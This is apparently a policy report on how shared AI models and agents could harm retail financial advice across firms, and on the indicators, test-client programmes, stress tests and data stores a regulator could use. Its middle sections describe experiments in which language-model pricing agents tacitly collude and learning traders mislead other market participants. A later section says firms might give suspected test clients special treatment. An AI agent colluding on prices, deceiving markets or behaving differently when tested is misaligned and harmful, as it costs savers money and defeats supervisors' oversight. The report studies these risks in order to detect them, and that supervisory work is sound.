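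Sharing a model can even make decisions worse on average. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) proved this for a simple hiring market in which two firms, in random order, each hire the best remaining candidate on their list. Suppose the true order of merit is Ann, Ben, Carl, but a shared algorithm ranks them Ann, Carl, Ben. The firms then hire Ann and Carl. If the second firm had made its own list, it might have ranked Ben above Carl and hired him.

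The theorem holds under two fairly natural conditions. For any level of human accuracy, there is a more accurate algorithm that both firms would rationally adopt, even though their combined hires would be better if neither did. This loss can occur without a crisis or other unusual event. The result depends on the algorithm being only somewhat better than people, because a nearly perfect shared ranking would pick the best candidates anyway.

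Kim and colleagues used real CVs and job descriptions to simulate how often an applicant is rejected by every firm. Each of 20 firms interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If the firms had chosen at random, about 0.3% of applicants (0.75^20) would have been rejected by all 20. When each firm ranked applicants with a model drawn at random from 20, the share was around 20%. If all the firms had used one model, it would have been 75%. Some of the applicants in the 20% may have been a poor fit for the job, so the figure does not measure how many were wrongly rejected.

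The same study also found an advantage in sharing a model. In a second simulation, each of 30 firms could hire one of 60 applicants, and applicants had their own preferences among the firms. Applicants who found jobs did best, by their own preferences, when all the firms used one model, because several firms wanted the same people, who could then choose between them. This measure leaves out applicants who found no job. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare in its model of a hiring market. However, people whom every firm rejects can still lose a lot when the overall loss is small.

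These results apply to credit and insurance better than to advice, because an advice firm has no fixed number of places and seldom turns away a client for ranking too low. In advice, the equivalent harm is that a second opinion no longer catches the first firm's mistake. The saver described earlier needs her £20,000 for a house deposit in six months. Suppose a typical agent wrongly recommends a share fund to 5% of such savers. If three firms' agents make independent mistakes, all three will give the wrong answer to one saver in 8,000. If the agents share the same weakness, all three could give the wrong answer to as many as one in 20, and those savers will feel more confident in it because three firms agreed.

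The clients most at risk are probably those whose answer about risk doesn't match their circumstances, such as a confident investor with a low income and no other savings. Tests by Ross and Lo suggest that several models would give too much weight to such an investor's confidence. Mills also warns that firms using similar models could withdraw services from the same customers at the same time, but he gives no example.

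Firms may be able to reduce the harm without making their decisions less accurate. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) describes earlier research showing that, for many tasks, equally accurate models make different predictions about individual people. Firms could therefore choose models that make different mistakes from one another. They would have to do this deliberately, because the models that score highest on general tests tend to make the same mistakes.

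### Agents that learn not to compete

Suppose two banks could each afford to pay 4.5% on savings, but both use pricing agents that have learned to stay at 4%. A saver with £10,000 loses £50 a year. An inspector at either bank would find an agent that followed its instructions, kept good records and never communicated with the other bank's agent.

*Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) tested whether language models would behave this way. In each run, two agents based on GPT-4 sold competing products for 300 rounds. They could see past prices and their own sales and profits, but could not message each other. Their instructions were to maximise long-run profit and did not mention cooperation. In the experiment's economic model, a product with a unit cost of £1 would sell for about £1.47 under full competition and about £1.92 if a monopolist owned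 both sellers. Each seller would earn about 50% more if both charged the higher price.

The researchers ran the experiment 21 times with each of two sets of instructions. The first repeated that the agent should protect profits, and the second mentioned that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales. Prices settled above the competitive level with both sets, but they were higher with the first, and profits came close to a monopolist's. A compliance officer reading either set would probably have approved it.

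About one sentence in 400 of the agents' written plans was about avoiding a price war. To test whether such sentences affected pricing, the researchers restarted runs from earlier points with an agent's notes replaced by a sentence about avoiding price wars, and prices rose substantially. This is stronger evidence than the notes alone, which might not have reflected what drove the agents' choices. In later versions of the experiment, the main result also held with GPT-5.2 and when the two firms used different agents.

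*AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) studied trading instead, using a simulated market and simpler algorithms that learn by trial and error. The AI traders knew an asset's true value. A trader who buys aggressively pushes the price towards that value and uses up the profit, so the traders earn more if they all hold back. They learned to hold back in two ways.

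In calm markets, where prices carried clear information, each trading algorithm learned that a large price movement would set off a period of aggressive trading that hurt everyone, and this threat kept them all cautious. In markets with a lot of random trading, the algorithms became cautious by mistake. When an aggressive trade lost a lot of money through bad luck, the algorithm dropped that strategy and never tried it often enough to learn that the loss was due to chance. A supervisor who looked for threats or retaliation would find none in the second case, although the algorithms' profits would still be above the competitive level.

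The paper reports 1,000 sessions of each experiment but describes the work as a proof of concept. The algorithms needed between 20 million and 50 billion rounds to settle. At one round a second, that would take from about eight months to almost 1,600 years, although a firm could train its algorithm faster in a simulation. Language models come already trained, so the experiment by Fish and colleagues is more relevant to firms that buy agents today.

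Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to the word "collusion" because the Wharton researchers themselves say there was no agreement, communication or intent. His objection matters legally, because competition authorities have traditionally looked for an agreement or communication between rivals. But a saver who earns 4% instead of 4.5% loses the same amount whether or not the firms had an agreement.

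A better reason for doubt is that the main pricing experiment had only two sellers. A saver can choose among dozens of banks, and one bank that wanted to grow could undercut the rest. Evidence from real markets is limited and comes from outside retail advice. Fish and colleagues cite research by Adams and others which found that markups, the gap between price and cost, grew faster at firms that adopted AI pricing, but those firms may have differed from their rivals in other ways.

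Learning agents might also manipulate prices. The AFM gives the example of spoofing, which means placing orders to create a false impression of supply or demand. Suppose an agent is trying to sell 10,000 shares at £5. By trial and error, it finds that other traders raise their offers to £5.02 if it first places several buy orders. It sells, cancels its buy orders and makes an extra £200. Nobody instructed it to deceive anyone, and it has no measure of whether the orders were misleading. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* describes a simulation in which a trading algorithm controlled a language model that posted on an invented social network. The algorithm learned to mislead another trader that followed the network's mood, and raised its own profit by about 50%.

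An agent that only recommends funds does not set prices, so this mechanism matters less for advice than the other three do. It matters more for savings rates, insurance premiums and loan rates, and for the trading costs inside the funds clients own.

### What regulators have observed

The AFM is mainly concerned with professional trading. It warns that a few firms with enough data and computing power could dominate trading, that similar models could react to stress in the same way, and that many models depend on the same outside information. Its main practical suggestion is that firms and supervisors test models together as well as individually. It also asks whether regulators need new powers to act when models that each follow the rules disrupt a market through their interactions. But the AFM found that fully autonomous trading by AI agents is not widespread, and it bases its warnings on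 academic research and a few incidents.

Mills applies similar reasoning to retail finance. He argues that concentration exposes many firms to the same supplier, automation lets a problem spread before anyone notices, and complexity hides it while it grows. Firms told him that they depend on a small group of US models and a handful of cloud companies. He adds that if enough customers let their own agents move their savings to the best rate, money could "in theory" flow between banks continuously and change how banks price accounts. He treats the other risks as future possibilities too.

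Neither regulator's report, nor any study described here, documents a case of AI agents at several firms harming retail advice clients in any of these four ways. This is only weak evidence that no such harm has occurred. Few firms in the UK regulators' survey used agents to communicate with customers, so there has been little automated advice in which a pattern could appear. Supervisors also lack comparable records from different firms, and *AI Agent Observability in Finance* found that almost all research that records how agents interact covers a single firm's system or a simulated market.

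## What would a regulator measure across the market for automated advice?

A supervisor looking for harms that build up across firms needs figures that no single firm can produce. Mills recommends that the FCA build tools to monitor complaints, pricing and Consumer Duty outcomes across firms in near real time, and to detect when many firms depend on the same model or data provider. He does not specify what those tools would calculate, but for automated advice, six indicators would cover most of what he describes.

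| Indicator | How to calculate it | Likely false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Concentration of recommended products | Square each product's share of recommendations and add up the squares | A cheap and suitable fund becomes more popular |
| Similarity between firms | Give two firms the same test client, add up the money they place alike, and average over all pairs of firms | The client's needs leave only one sensible answer |
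| Change after a model update | Change in the rate of unsuitable advice at firms that updated, minus the change at firms that did not | Something else happened to the updating firms in the same week |
| Gap between customer groups | Difference in the rate of unsuitable advice between groups with similar needs | The groups use different firms |
| Complaints and reversals | Complaints, or purchases that clients undo within six months, per 1,000 recommendations | A market fall, or an advertising campaign by a claims company |
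| Dependence on models | Share of all recommendations that rely on each model version | A firm uses the model only to draft letters |

### A small rise at twenty firms

Suppose 20 firms each make 1,000 automated recommendations a month, and over several years 2.0% of them have been unsuitable. One month the rate is 2.6% at every firm, so each has 26 unsuitable recommendations instead of the usual 20. To judge whether chance could explain the extra six, a statistician divides the rise by its standard error, which is the typical size of chance variation in the rate. If *p*₀ is the usual rate, *p* the new one and *n* the number of recommendations, the result is

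*z* = (*p* − *p*₀) / √(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀) / *n*)

For one firm, the standard error is 0.44 percentage points, so a rise of 0.6 points gives a *z* of 0.6 / 0.44, or about 1.4. A firm whose agent had not changed would see a rise this large in about one month in ten, and few compliance teams would investigate. Mills expects this after a model update, when each firm may see "only marginal signals".

Together, the 20 firms make 520 unsuitable recommendations instead of 400. The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of recommendations, so for 20,000 of them it is 0.10 points, and *z* is about 6.1. If the recommendations were independent, chance would produce such a rise less than once in a million months. A regulator would need about five months of data from one firm before it could expect *z* to reach 3, a common threshold for investigating, but only about five working days of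 data from all 20.

The calculation treats the usual rate as known. If the supervisor could compare only with the previous month, chance would affect both figures, and *z* would fall to 0.9 for one firm and 4.0 for all 20.

Shared models cause a more serious problem because errors at different firms are no longer independent. If all 20 firms rent one model, anything that makes it a little worse in a given month, such as a run of unusual questions from clients, raises the error rate at every firm at once. Pooling the firms' results then averages out the errors specific to each firm, but not the ones they share.

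The regulator can correct for correlated errors by multiplying the variance (the standard error squared) by 1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*, where *n* is the number of recommendations and *ρ* is the correlation between the errors in any two of them. With 20,000 recommendations, a correlation of just 0.001 makes the variance about 21 times as large.

| Correlation between errors (*ρ*) | Typical monthly swing that all firms share | *z* for the pooled rise |
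|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 6.1 |
| 0.0001 | 0.14 points | 3.5 |
| 0.001 | 0.44 points | 1.3 |

In the last row, a rise of 0.6 points is hardly unusual, because the whole market's rate often moves by 0.44 points in a month. The extra 120 clients still received unsuitable advice, but the simple formula overstates the evidence for a lasting change. A supervisor can avoid guessing *ρ* by calculating the pooled rate for each of the past 24 months and comparing the new rise with the normal variation.

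She should also check whether the firms share an AI reviewer, since an update to it could raise every firm's recorded rate at once.

Watching many figures also produces false alarms. If the supervisor tracks 200 series a month and investigates whenever *z* exceeds 2, she would open four or five pointless investigations a month even if nothing had changed and the formula were right. With a threshold of 3, she would open about one every four months but notice real problems later. A-Team Insight's *Insights from the Mills Review for Wholesale Surveillance* warns that near-continuous supervision could generate noise "at regulatory scale", and that a signal connected across firms is not automatically evidence of misconduct. It gives the example of a surveillance alert inside a firm, set off by the phrase "tweak the contract" in a conversation about a kitchen renovation.

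Mills wants the FCA to set its thresholds so that closer monitoring does not discourage firms from innovating. A threshold should therefore include the size of the harm as well as *z*, because with enough data even a rise from 2.00% to 2.05% would be statistically significant.

### When recommendations concentrate on one fund

Suppose three funds account for all automated recommendations to a certain type of client, with shares of 60%, 25% and 15%. A few months later the shares are 80%, 12% and 8%. A supervisor can measure this concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squared shares, which competition authorities use to measure how far a few companies dominate a market.

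Before: 0.60² + 0.25² + 0.15² = 0.445

After: 0.80² + 0.12² + 0.08² = 0.661

An index of 1 would mean that every client was told to buy the same fund, and three equally popular funds would give 0.333. Dividing 1 by the index gives the equivalent number of equally popular funds, which is easier to picture. That number has fallen from 2.2 to 1.5.

The rise does not show harm, because the index contains no information about the funds. If they charge 0.2%, 0.9% and 1.4% a year, in order of popularity, the average charge has fallen from 0.56% to 0.38% and clients are better off. If the charges are reversed, so that the most popular fund costs 1.4%, the index is still 0.661 but the average charge has risen from 1.10% to 1.24%.

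The index can also rise without any agent changing its advice. The least popular fund may have closed to new investors, or more of the month's clients may have been young people with decades to invest, to whom agents already usually recommended the first fund. Recalculating the index separately for each type of client would show whether a change in the mix of clients had caused the rise.

The supervisor needs to know the size of the fund to judge whether concentration is dangerous. If agents direct £80 million a month into an index fund worth £40 billion, they add 0.2% to it each month. The same money would add 20% to a fund worth £400 million, whose manager might struggle to sell if the agents changed their recommendation. A useful alarm would therefore require a rise in the concentration index together with a large flow relative to the fund, or a rise in the average charge.

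### Similar clients, different groups and complaints

Concentration can stay low while firms become more alike, for instance if they all spread clients' money over the same 50 funds. The supervisor can measure similarity directly by giving two firms the same test client. Suppose one recommends 60% global shares and 40% bonds, and the other recommends 50% global shares, 20% bonds and 30% cash. They agree on 50% in shares and 20% in bonds, so the overlap is 70%. The indicator is the average overlap across all pairs of firms, which means 435 pairs for 30 firms.

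The regulator should calculate the overlap in firms' recommendations for specific funds and again for broad types of investment, because firms with no funds in common can still all recommend leaving shares. A high overlap means little on its own, since every firm should recommend cash to someone who needs the money in six months. A rise from 55% to 75% over a year on the same test clients would be more informative than either figure alone.

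A supervisor should calculate the gap between customer groups within each firm as well as across the market, because a gap can exist across the market even when no firm treats the groups differently. Suppose one firm gives unsuitable advice to 1% of its clients and another to 4%, whatever their age. If 80% of older clients but only 20% of younger ones use the second firm, 3.4% of older clients receive unsuitable advice, compared with 1.6% of younger ones, a gap of 1.8 points. Older clients are worse served, but the supervisor would find no age bias in the second firm's agent, so the remedy is to improve that firm's advice.

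Regulators should count each complaint or reversal against the month when the advice was given. Otherwise a firm that gave bad advice in March and corrected its agent in April would look worst in the autumn, when clients read their statements. Comparing the agents' clients with human advisers' clients helps to rule out a market fall or a claims company's campaign as the cause of a rise in complaints or reversals. An agent with a mandate to trade may undo its own purchase, so the records have to show whether the client or the agent reversed it.

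### Mapping which firms depend on which models

A supervisor who knows which model each firm uses can group the other indicators by model. For each firm, she would record the model's provider and exact version, what the firm uses the model for, and how many recommendations depend on it. The number of recommendations matters because counting firms alone can mislead. If one firm makes 10,000 recommendations a month and 19 others make 500 each, a model that only the large firm uses accounts for 5% of the firms but 51% of the recommendations.

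Current surveys give only a rough outline of which providers financial firms use. Cambridge Judge Business School's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* found that 76% of the financial firms surveyed used models from OpenAI, 57% from Google, 35% from Anthropic and 15% from DeepSeek. Those shares total 183%, so many firms use more than one provider. In the UK, the three largest model providers held 44% of reported relationships in 2024, according to the Bank of England. Its 2026 survey found that the three largest cloud and computing providers held 79% of the relationships in their category, DIGIT reports. None of these figures shows whether a firm uses a model for advice or to help programmers.

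The map would be incomplete at first. A small firm may not know whose model it uses, because it may buy an advice product from a supplier that rents the model from another company. In the UK survey, 34% of respondents named limited transparency into outside AI systems as a constraint on using them. The supervisor could fill many of the gaps by asking the few dozen suppliers instead of thousands of firms.

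The map is worth drawing early, before most advice depends on agents. In its November *Financial Stability Report* (2026), the Bank of England said that advances in AI were deepening connections across the financial system through common technologies and providers.

### Sending the same test clients to every provider

Firms' own data arrive late, cover different clients and reflect each firm's view of what is suitable. A regulator can avoid these problems by using test clients to put the same questions to every provider at regular intervals. The tests should include general-purpose assistants, because about 26% of UK adults trust them for financial advice, according to Mills' research.

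Suppose the programme covers 35 firms and five assistants, and the supervisor can run 1,000 conversations with each of them per round. It could test 40 client profiles 25 times each or 200 profiles five times each. If a fault affects 2% of client types, 40 profiles have a 55% chance of including at least one of them, while 200 have a 98% chance. More profiles are therefore better than more repeats, although a few repeats are necessary because an agent's answers vary. The profiles should follow the mix of people who use automated advice, with extra cases from groups at higher risk, such as people in debt. The supervisor would weight the results so that the extra cases do not distort the average.

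She needs to repeat some profiles with each provider to measure change, and replace others so that providers can't tune their agents to the test. She could replace a quarter of the profiles each round and measure change only on those that both rounds share. With quarterly rounds, a bad update could go unnoticed for nearly three months, so she could also test a smaller set of 20 profiles every week, with five runs each. Those 100 conversations are too few to judge one firm, but 12 firms on the same model would provide 1,200 a week.

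Testers should use the assistants as the public does, through the ordinary app with a new account, because a provider's service for software developers may run the same model with different instructions and without web search. They should also record refusals separately. An assistant that declines to recommend any fund has not given unsuitable advice, but counting its refusals as good answers would make it look better than a firm that tried to help.

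A full year would involve 368,000 conversations. The prices below are assumptions, chosen to show where the money would go.

| Item | Assumption | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| AI to play the clients and grade the advice | 368,000 conversations at 20p | £74,000 |
| Experts to check a random 1% of the grades | 3,680 conversations at £15 | £55,000 |
| Human mystery shoppers | 400 visits at £150 | £60,000 |
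| Staff to design profiles and follow up results | Six people at £100,000 | £600,000 |

The total cost is about £790,000, and more than three-quarters of it is for staff. Doubling the number of conversations would add only about 16% to the cost, so the budget limits how many results the team can investigate far more than how many it can collect.

The risk that firms will recognise test clients is a harder problem than the cost of testing. An advice firm has to check who its clients are, and an invented person has no passport or credit history. If firms give the supervisor separate access for testing, they know that every client who uses it is a test. Even without separate access, test clients may stand out because they arrive in bursts, spell perfectly, have round sums of money and never buy anything. If 15 firms rent one model, its provider could also see what no single firm can, such as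 the same saver with the same £20,000 house deposit appearing at all 15 in one night.

Varying the wording and the amounts, and spreading the conversations over several weeks, would make the tests less obvious. As a check, the mystery shoppers would be real people with real documents who report their own circumstances, and the supervisor would put closely matching profiles through the test entrance. If 1% of the advice is unsuitable in the open tests but 5% is unsuitable in 200 visits by shoppers, the true rate for shoppers is plausibly between about 3% and 9%, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference. The firm might be deliberately giving test clients special treatment, or real people might explain themselves less clearly. In either case, the open tests would make the advice look better than it is. A rule against treating suspected test clients differently would also help, because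 special treatment would then be a breach in itself.

### Was it the model or the market?

When advice changes at many firms at once, the firms may have received the same model update or reacted to the same news. Comparing them with firms that use other models can help a supervisor distinguish between these causes. Suppose that 12 of the 20 firms in the earlier example rent model X, which its provider updated at the start of the month, and the other eight use different models. If the rate of unsuitable advice rose from 2.0% to 2.6% in both groups, the update is an unlikely cause, and the supervisor should look for something that affected all 20 firms, such as a market fall or an error in a shared list of funds.

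Now suppose the rate rose to 3.0% at the 12 firms and stayed at 2.0% at the other eight. The pooled rate is still 2.6%, but the extra unsuitable advice all comes from firms on model X. Economists call this comparison difference in differences:

Effect of the update = (3.0 − 2.0) − (2.0 − 2.0) = 1.0 percentage point

If the rate at the other eight firms had risen to 2.2%, the supervisor would attribute 0.2 points to the market and 0.8 to the update.

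This comparison works only if the two groups would have changed in the same way without the update. They might not have if, for example, the firms on model X serve younger clients who ask more questions when markets fall. She can check whether the groups changed together in earlier months, including months when markets fell but there was no update. The other models may also share some of model X's weaknesses, as the laboratory tests of correlated errors suggest, and a fault common to all of them would look like a market event.

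The comparison group may also be small. If firms giving advice used OpenAI's models as widely as the firms in the Cambridge survey, only about five of 20 would not use them. Firms that use the same provider but have not yet installed the update can be a second comparison group. If each firm's rate rises in the month it installs the update, the evidence that the update caused the rise is much stronger, because a market event would not follow the firms' installation dates.

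The supervisor can use test clients to separate the causes by experiment. She asks a firm to run the old and new versions of the model in a test environment, each with market data from before and after the fall. The table shows how often the agent might recommend a share fund in each case to a saver who needs the money in six months.

| | Data from before the fall | Data from after the fall |
|---|---|---|
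| Old version | 2% | 2% |
| New version | 5% | 5% |

This pattern suggests that the update caused the rise. If both versions had gone from 2% to 5% with the later data, the cause would be the market. A rise only in the bottom right-hand cell would mean that the new version handles falling markets badly, a fault that a test in calm conditions or a test of the old version would have missed. The experiment has to take place while the provider still offers both versions.

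### Stress tests with many agents

Every indicator so far describes advice that agents have already given. To learn what they would do in a crisis, a supervisor has to simulate one. The Bank of England told MPs in April that it was simulating AI risks, with a focus on herding that could amplify a sell-off, according to Reuters' *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026). In June the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, launched a simulated market with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank. BIS's *Project Logos* (2026) describes a plan to use this market to compare fund managers based on language models with managers that follow fixed rules. BIS also plans to find out what makes their decisions correlate, whether stress amplifies the correlation, and which interventions change it.

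Project Logos studies professional portfolio managers, but a stress test for retail advice would need the agents that firms actually use. Each firm would run its agent in a test environment on the same 200 test clients, first in normal conditions and then after the same shock, say a 10% fall in share prices. The supervisor would scale up the recommended sales to the firms' real clients and estimate how far those sales would push prices down. Each firm would then run its agent again with the lower prices. The danger lies in agents reacting to one another, which only this second round would measure.

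Suppose the firms' clients hold £10 billion of shares. For each 1% fall, the agents recommend selling 0.4% of them, or £40 million, and clients always follow the advice. If each £100 million of sales lowers prices by 0.5%, a fall of 1% causes a further fall of 0.2%, which causes one of 0.04%, and so on. With *r* as the ratio of each fall to the one before,

Total fall = initial fall / (1 − *r*) = 10% / (1 − 0.2) = 12.5%

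If the agents react twice as strongly, *r* is 0.4 and the total fall is 16.7%. Doubling the reaction therefore more than doubles the extra fall, from 2.5 to 6.7 percentage points. At an *r* of 1 or more, the calculation would have no stable answer, and only buyers from outside the group could stop the fall.

The result depends heavily on how much sales lower prices, which is more when buyers are scarce, and on how many clients would follow the advice. The agents cannot supply either number. If only 30% of clients followed the advice, *r* would drop from 0.2 to 0.06 and the total fall would be 10.6%. An agent with a mandate to trade can sell without waiting for the client to decide, so the same recommendations become more dangerous as clients delegate more. The supervisor should therefore publish a range of results instead of one figure, and repeat the test with safeguards in place. If human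 approval halved the agents' sales in the first example, the total fall would be 11.1%.

Regulators could test how agents handle deposits as well as shares. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for risks to the whole financial system, is also concerned that agents could move deposits faster and leave banks and regulators less time to respond. A regulator could give every agent the same false rumour about a bank and measure how much money they would move within a day. The committee thinks systemically important functions still make limited use of agents, so for now such a test would mostly provide a baseline.

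The Bank has not committed to a market-wide exercise of this kind. Turmoil caused by AI is one option for its next system-wide exploratory scenario, which tests how banks, insurers and investors affect one another under stress, but the Bank had not decided by October, according to Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026). Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026) reports that the Bank has decided to include threats from advanced AI in its 2027 operational resilience test. That test covers cyberattacks and disrupted services, so a firm could pass it even if its AI agent would tell every client to sell at the same time.

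## How would the data reach the regulator, and at what cost?

Suppose a supervisor wants to know how many clients own Fund A because an agent read its charge as 0.45%. The records she needs are spread across thirty firms. If the firms had already sent every decision to a central store, she could search it herself. If they had kept their records, she could send all thirty the same query and add up the answers, or have a software agent query each firm's systems and follow up anything odd.

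### Reporting every decision to a central store

With a central store, each firm converts its agents' records into the common format every night and sends them to the store. The store rejects entries with missing or impossible values, the firms correct them, and the store joins the records that share a task reference. The supervisor can then, within minutes, list every purchase based on the wrong charge without alerting any firm. She can also use old records to answer new questions, as long as the format included the necessary fields.

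The US has such a store for trading, the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT), which covers orders for shares and options. It grew out of the "flash crash" of May 2010, when the Dow Jones index of US shares fell about 9% in under an hour, according to CFO Brew's *SEC eliminates collection of names, addresses from Consolidated Audit Trail* (2025). US regulators took almost five months to publish a full account because they had to piece together records from many exchanges and brokers. The SEC proposed a single database on 26 May, less than three weeks after the crash, according to the timeline in its *Rule 613 (Consolidated Audit Trail)*.

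Building the Consolidated Audit Trail took 14 years. According to the SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026), the agency adopted the rule in 2012 and approved the exchanges' plan in 2016, and the exchanges reported in July 2024 that the system was complete.

The CAT links orders through what the SEC calls a daisy chain. Suppose a client places an order with a broker, which labels it A17. That broker passes the order to a second broker, which labels it B52 and sends it to an exchange. The exchange labels it X90. Each company reports the label it received and the label it gave. The database matches A17 to B52 and B52 to X90, then gives the whole chain one code. An investigator can then follow the order from the client to the trade, including changes and cancellations. Cancelled orders are important evidence of spoofing.

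Brokers have until the next trading morning to report to the CAT, and correcting and linking the records takes several more days. In September 2025 the SEC relaxed the requirement for next-day links to reduce costs, according to Morrison Foerster's *U.S. SEC Relaxes CAT Requirements*. A central store like this would not give the FCA the near real-time view that Mills wants.

### Why the CAT cost more than planned

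In 2016 the SEC expected the database to cost about $55.8 million a year to run. The exchanges' first budget for 2025 was more than $248 million, and the 2026 budget is about $156 million after cost cuts.

Most of the overrun came from volume. The 2016 plan allowed for 58 billion records a day, or about 14.6 trillion a year, but the CAT took in 154 trillion events in 2024. Options accounted for much of the growth. On a typical day in January 2017, US options markets produced 8.8 billion price quotes, and by March 2025 they produced 243.8 billion. Dividing the 2025 budget by the 2024 volume gives a cost of about $1.60 per million events, less than half the roughly $3.80 implied by the original plan.

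These figures leave out what brokers and exchanges spend preparing their reports. In 2016 the SEC put the total cost to the industry at about $1.7 billion a year, around 30 times its estimate for running the database.

The industry has fought over who should pay. In July 2025 the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, struck down the SEC's 2023 funding model. According to FindKnowDo's *SEC Adopts Two-Year Interim CAT Funding Model*, the main reason was that the SEC had not adequately justified letting exchanges pass their costs on to brokers. In March 2026 the SEC approved an interim model that splits the cost of each trade equally among the exchange, the buyer's broker and the seller's broker. Opponents had challenged it in the same court by the following week.

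On 20 November 2026 the SEC proposed to take over the database. Congress would pay for it, and brokers and exchanges would report much the same data to the SEC or a company it appoints. Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026) reports that 29 exchanges and associations currently share control and that the SEC will accept comments until 25 January 2027. Nasdaq, Citadel and the securities industry's trade group SIFMA are among those that supported public funding, which would relieve them of the fees. SIFMA also blames the present governance for "insular decision making" and large cost overruns in *It's Time for the SEC to Take Direct Control of the CAT*.

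Randall (2026), in *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail to cut costs*, attributes more than $100 million in annual savings to the proposal. Much of that saving may predate the proposal, since the audit trail's budget had already fallen by about $92 million between 2025 and 2026.

### The dispute over personal data

The original plan would have put customers' names, addresses, dates of birth and social security numbers in the CAT. In 2020 the SEC exempted the exchanges from collecting social security numbers, dates of birth and individuals' account numbers. In February 2025 it extended the exemption to the names, addresses and birth years of US individuals. In January 2026 it made these changes permanent and allowed the exchanges to delete the personal details they already held.

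The CAT now identifies each customer by a code. An investigator can still follow one person's trades across several brokers but has to ask a broker for the person's name. The extra step takes time, but a thief who copied the database would not get investors' names.

The American Securities Association, which led the industry's opposition, called the CAT "a honeypot of sensitive investor information" that exposed Americans to foreign hackers and warrantless surveillance. *Sensitive-data lapse at SEC intensifies calls to strip CAT* (Randall, 2026) reports that the association also pointed to an investigation into leaked SEC case files. The leak is weak evidence about the CAT's own security because it concerned case files, but it does show that moving a database from the exchanges to the SEC would not remove the risk.

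### Which lessons carry over to advice

The CAT's volume problem hardly applies to advice. If UK agents made 100 million recommendations a year and each left 20 log entries, the year's 2 billion entries would equal about 0.3% of what the CAT received on an average trading day in 2024. Even if each recommendation came with a megabyte of conversation and documents, a year's records would fit into 100 terabytes, which a cloud company might store for about £24,000 a year.

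Firms would face the same internal costs, and there would be the same dispute over who pays. Regulated firms already fund the FCA through annual fees, so Parliament would not need to create a new funding model. But a firm with 200 clients and no AI agents would object to paying for a store of decisions made by other firms' agents. The FCA should decide how to split the cost before it builds anything.

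Advice records would raise a worse privacy problem than trade records. A trade record shows that someone bought 200 shares, while an advice record may show that a client was widowed in March, takes medication for depression and owes her brother £9,000. Replacing her name with a code would protect her less than it protects an investor in the CAT, because her job, her town and the month her husband died could be enough to identify her. Software could delete those details, but a supervisor may need them to judge whether the advice was suitable.

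A central store for advice should therefore hold only a few structured facts, such as the client's age band, the product, the amount, the charge and the model version. The conversations would stay at the firm until an inspector had a reason to ask for them.

### Leaving the data with firms

US regulators relied on requests to firms long before the CAT existed. They used to send brokers paper questionnaires, known as blue sheets after the colour of the forms. In the late 1980s they replaced these with electronic requests in a universal format. The broker must supply standard details of the trades, including the price, the account number and the customer's name and address. The SEC still uses the system, partly because the CAT no longer holds names.

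The SEC has also found limits to this approach. Blue sheets contain only completed trades, so they omit the orders that a suspected spoofer cancelled. The SEC says that combining the older sources was cumbersome, slow and prone to error.

To audit advice, the supervisor would write one query, such as "How many recommendations of Fund A since 1 July relied on a charge of 0.45%?" Each of the thirty firms would run it on its own records and return a number. If the firms automated this, she could have all the answers within minutes. If staff prepared them by hand, she would have to wait for the slowest firm. If each firm had a 95% chance of answering within a week, the chance of all thirty doing so would be only 21%.

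A firm that writes its own answer can also leave out records. The supervisor could check for this with invented test clients. If one firm had recommended Fund A to 20 of them, she could ask for the records behind the firm's count and look for those 20. If the firm had dropped a random 10% of its records, there would be an 88% chance that at least one of the 20 was missing. This check would not catch a firm that recognised the test clients and kept their records intact, so she would also need to inspect some real clients' files.

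Even counts can reveal information about individuals. A query about widowed teachers aged 58 in a small town may return a count of one, and a second query could then reveal what that person owes. Firms can refuse to return counts below ten, or use differential privacy, which adds small random errors to each answer.

Firms can calculate a total without showing anyone their own figures. Suppose three firms have 12, 7 and 20 affected clients. Each firm splits its count into three random numbers that add up to it, keeps one and sends one to each of the other firms. Each firm then adds the number it kept to the two it received and reports only that sum. The three reported sums add up to 39, the total for all three firms.

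| | Held by firm 1 | Held by firm 2 | Held by firm 3 | True count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm 1's count, split | 50 | −80 | 42 | 12 |
| Firm 2's count, split | −31 | 15 | 23 | 7 |
| Firm 3's count, split | 8 | 64 | −52 | 20 |
| Sum | 27 | −1 | 13 | 39 |

The supervisor adds 27, −1 and 13 to get the correct total, 39, but cannot tell how many of those clients belong to each firm. This is a simple form of secure multiparty computation. She can use it to estimate how far a problem has spread, but not to find the firm responsible.

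### The Agentic Supervisory Model

A fixed query can't be adapted to the answers it returns, so if one firm reports 400 affected clients and the rest report about 20 each, somebody has to ask why. Mills describes today's supervision as a cycle in which firms interpret their obligations, assemble evidence and submit returns, and supervisors then review the material and ask more questions. Under the Agentic Supervisory Model, the regulator's agents would do more of this follow-up.

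Mills recommends building the model in phases. The FCA would first give its staff AI tools for authorising firms, supervising them and enforcing the rules. It would then prepare for agents that sort firms' submissions, test the evidence against the FCA's expectations, draft requests for information and eventually exchange messages with firms' own agents. System-wide tools would look for patterns across firms. The FCA would also have to retrain its staff and replace some periodic reports with data that firms send in response to events, which Mills thinks could spare firms some one-off requests.

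Mills would let the FCA's own AI go as far as the approver stage but not the observer stage. For example, if three firms reported a jump in early withdrawals in the same week, an FCA agent could link the reports, query each firm's system for the model version it was running and draft a request for 50 client files. A supervisor would decide whether to send the request.

That limit is sensible but unclear in some cases. Mills makes human supervisors responsible for engagement with firms "outside agent-to-agent communication". The question about model versions went between agents, so it might not need approval, even though a firm might feel as obliged to answer it as any other question from its regulator. The FCA would have to define which questions its agents may ask without approval, most simply by listing them.

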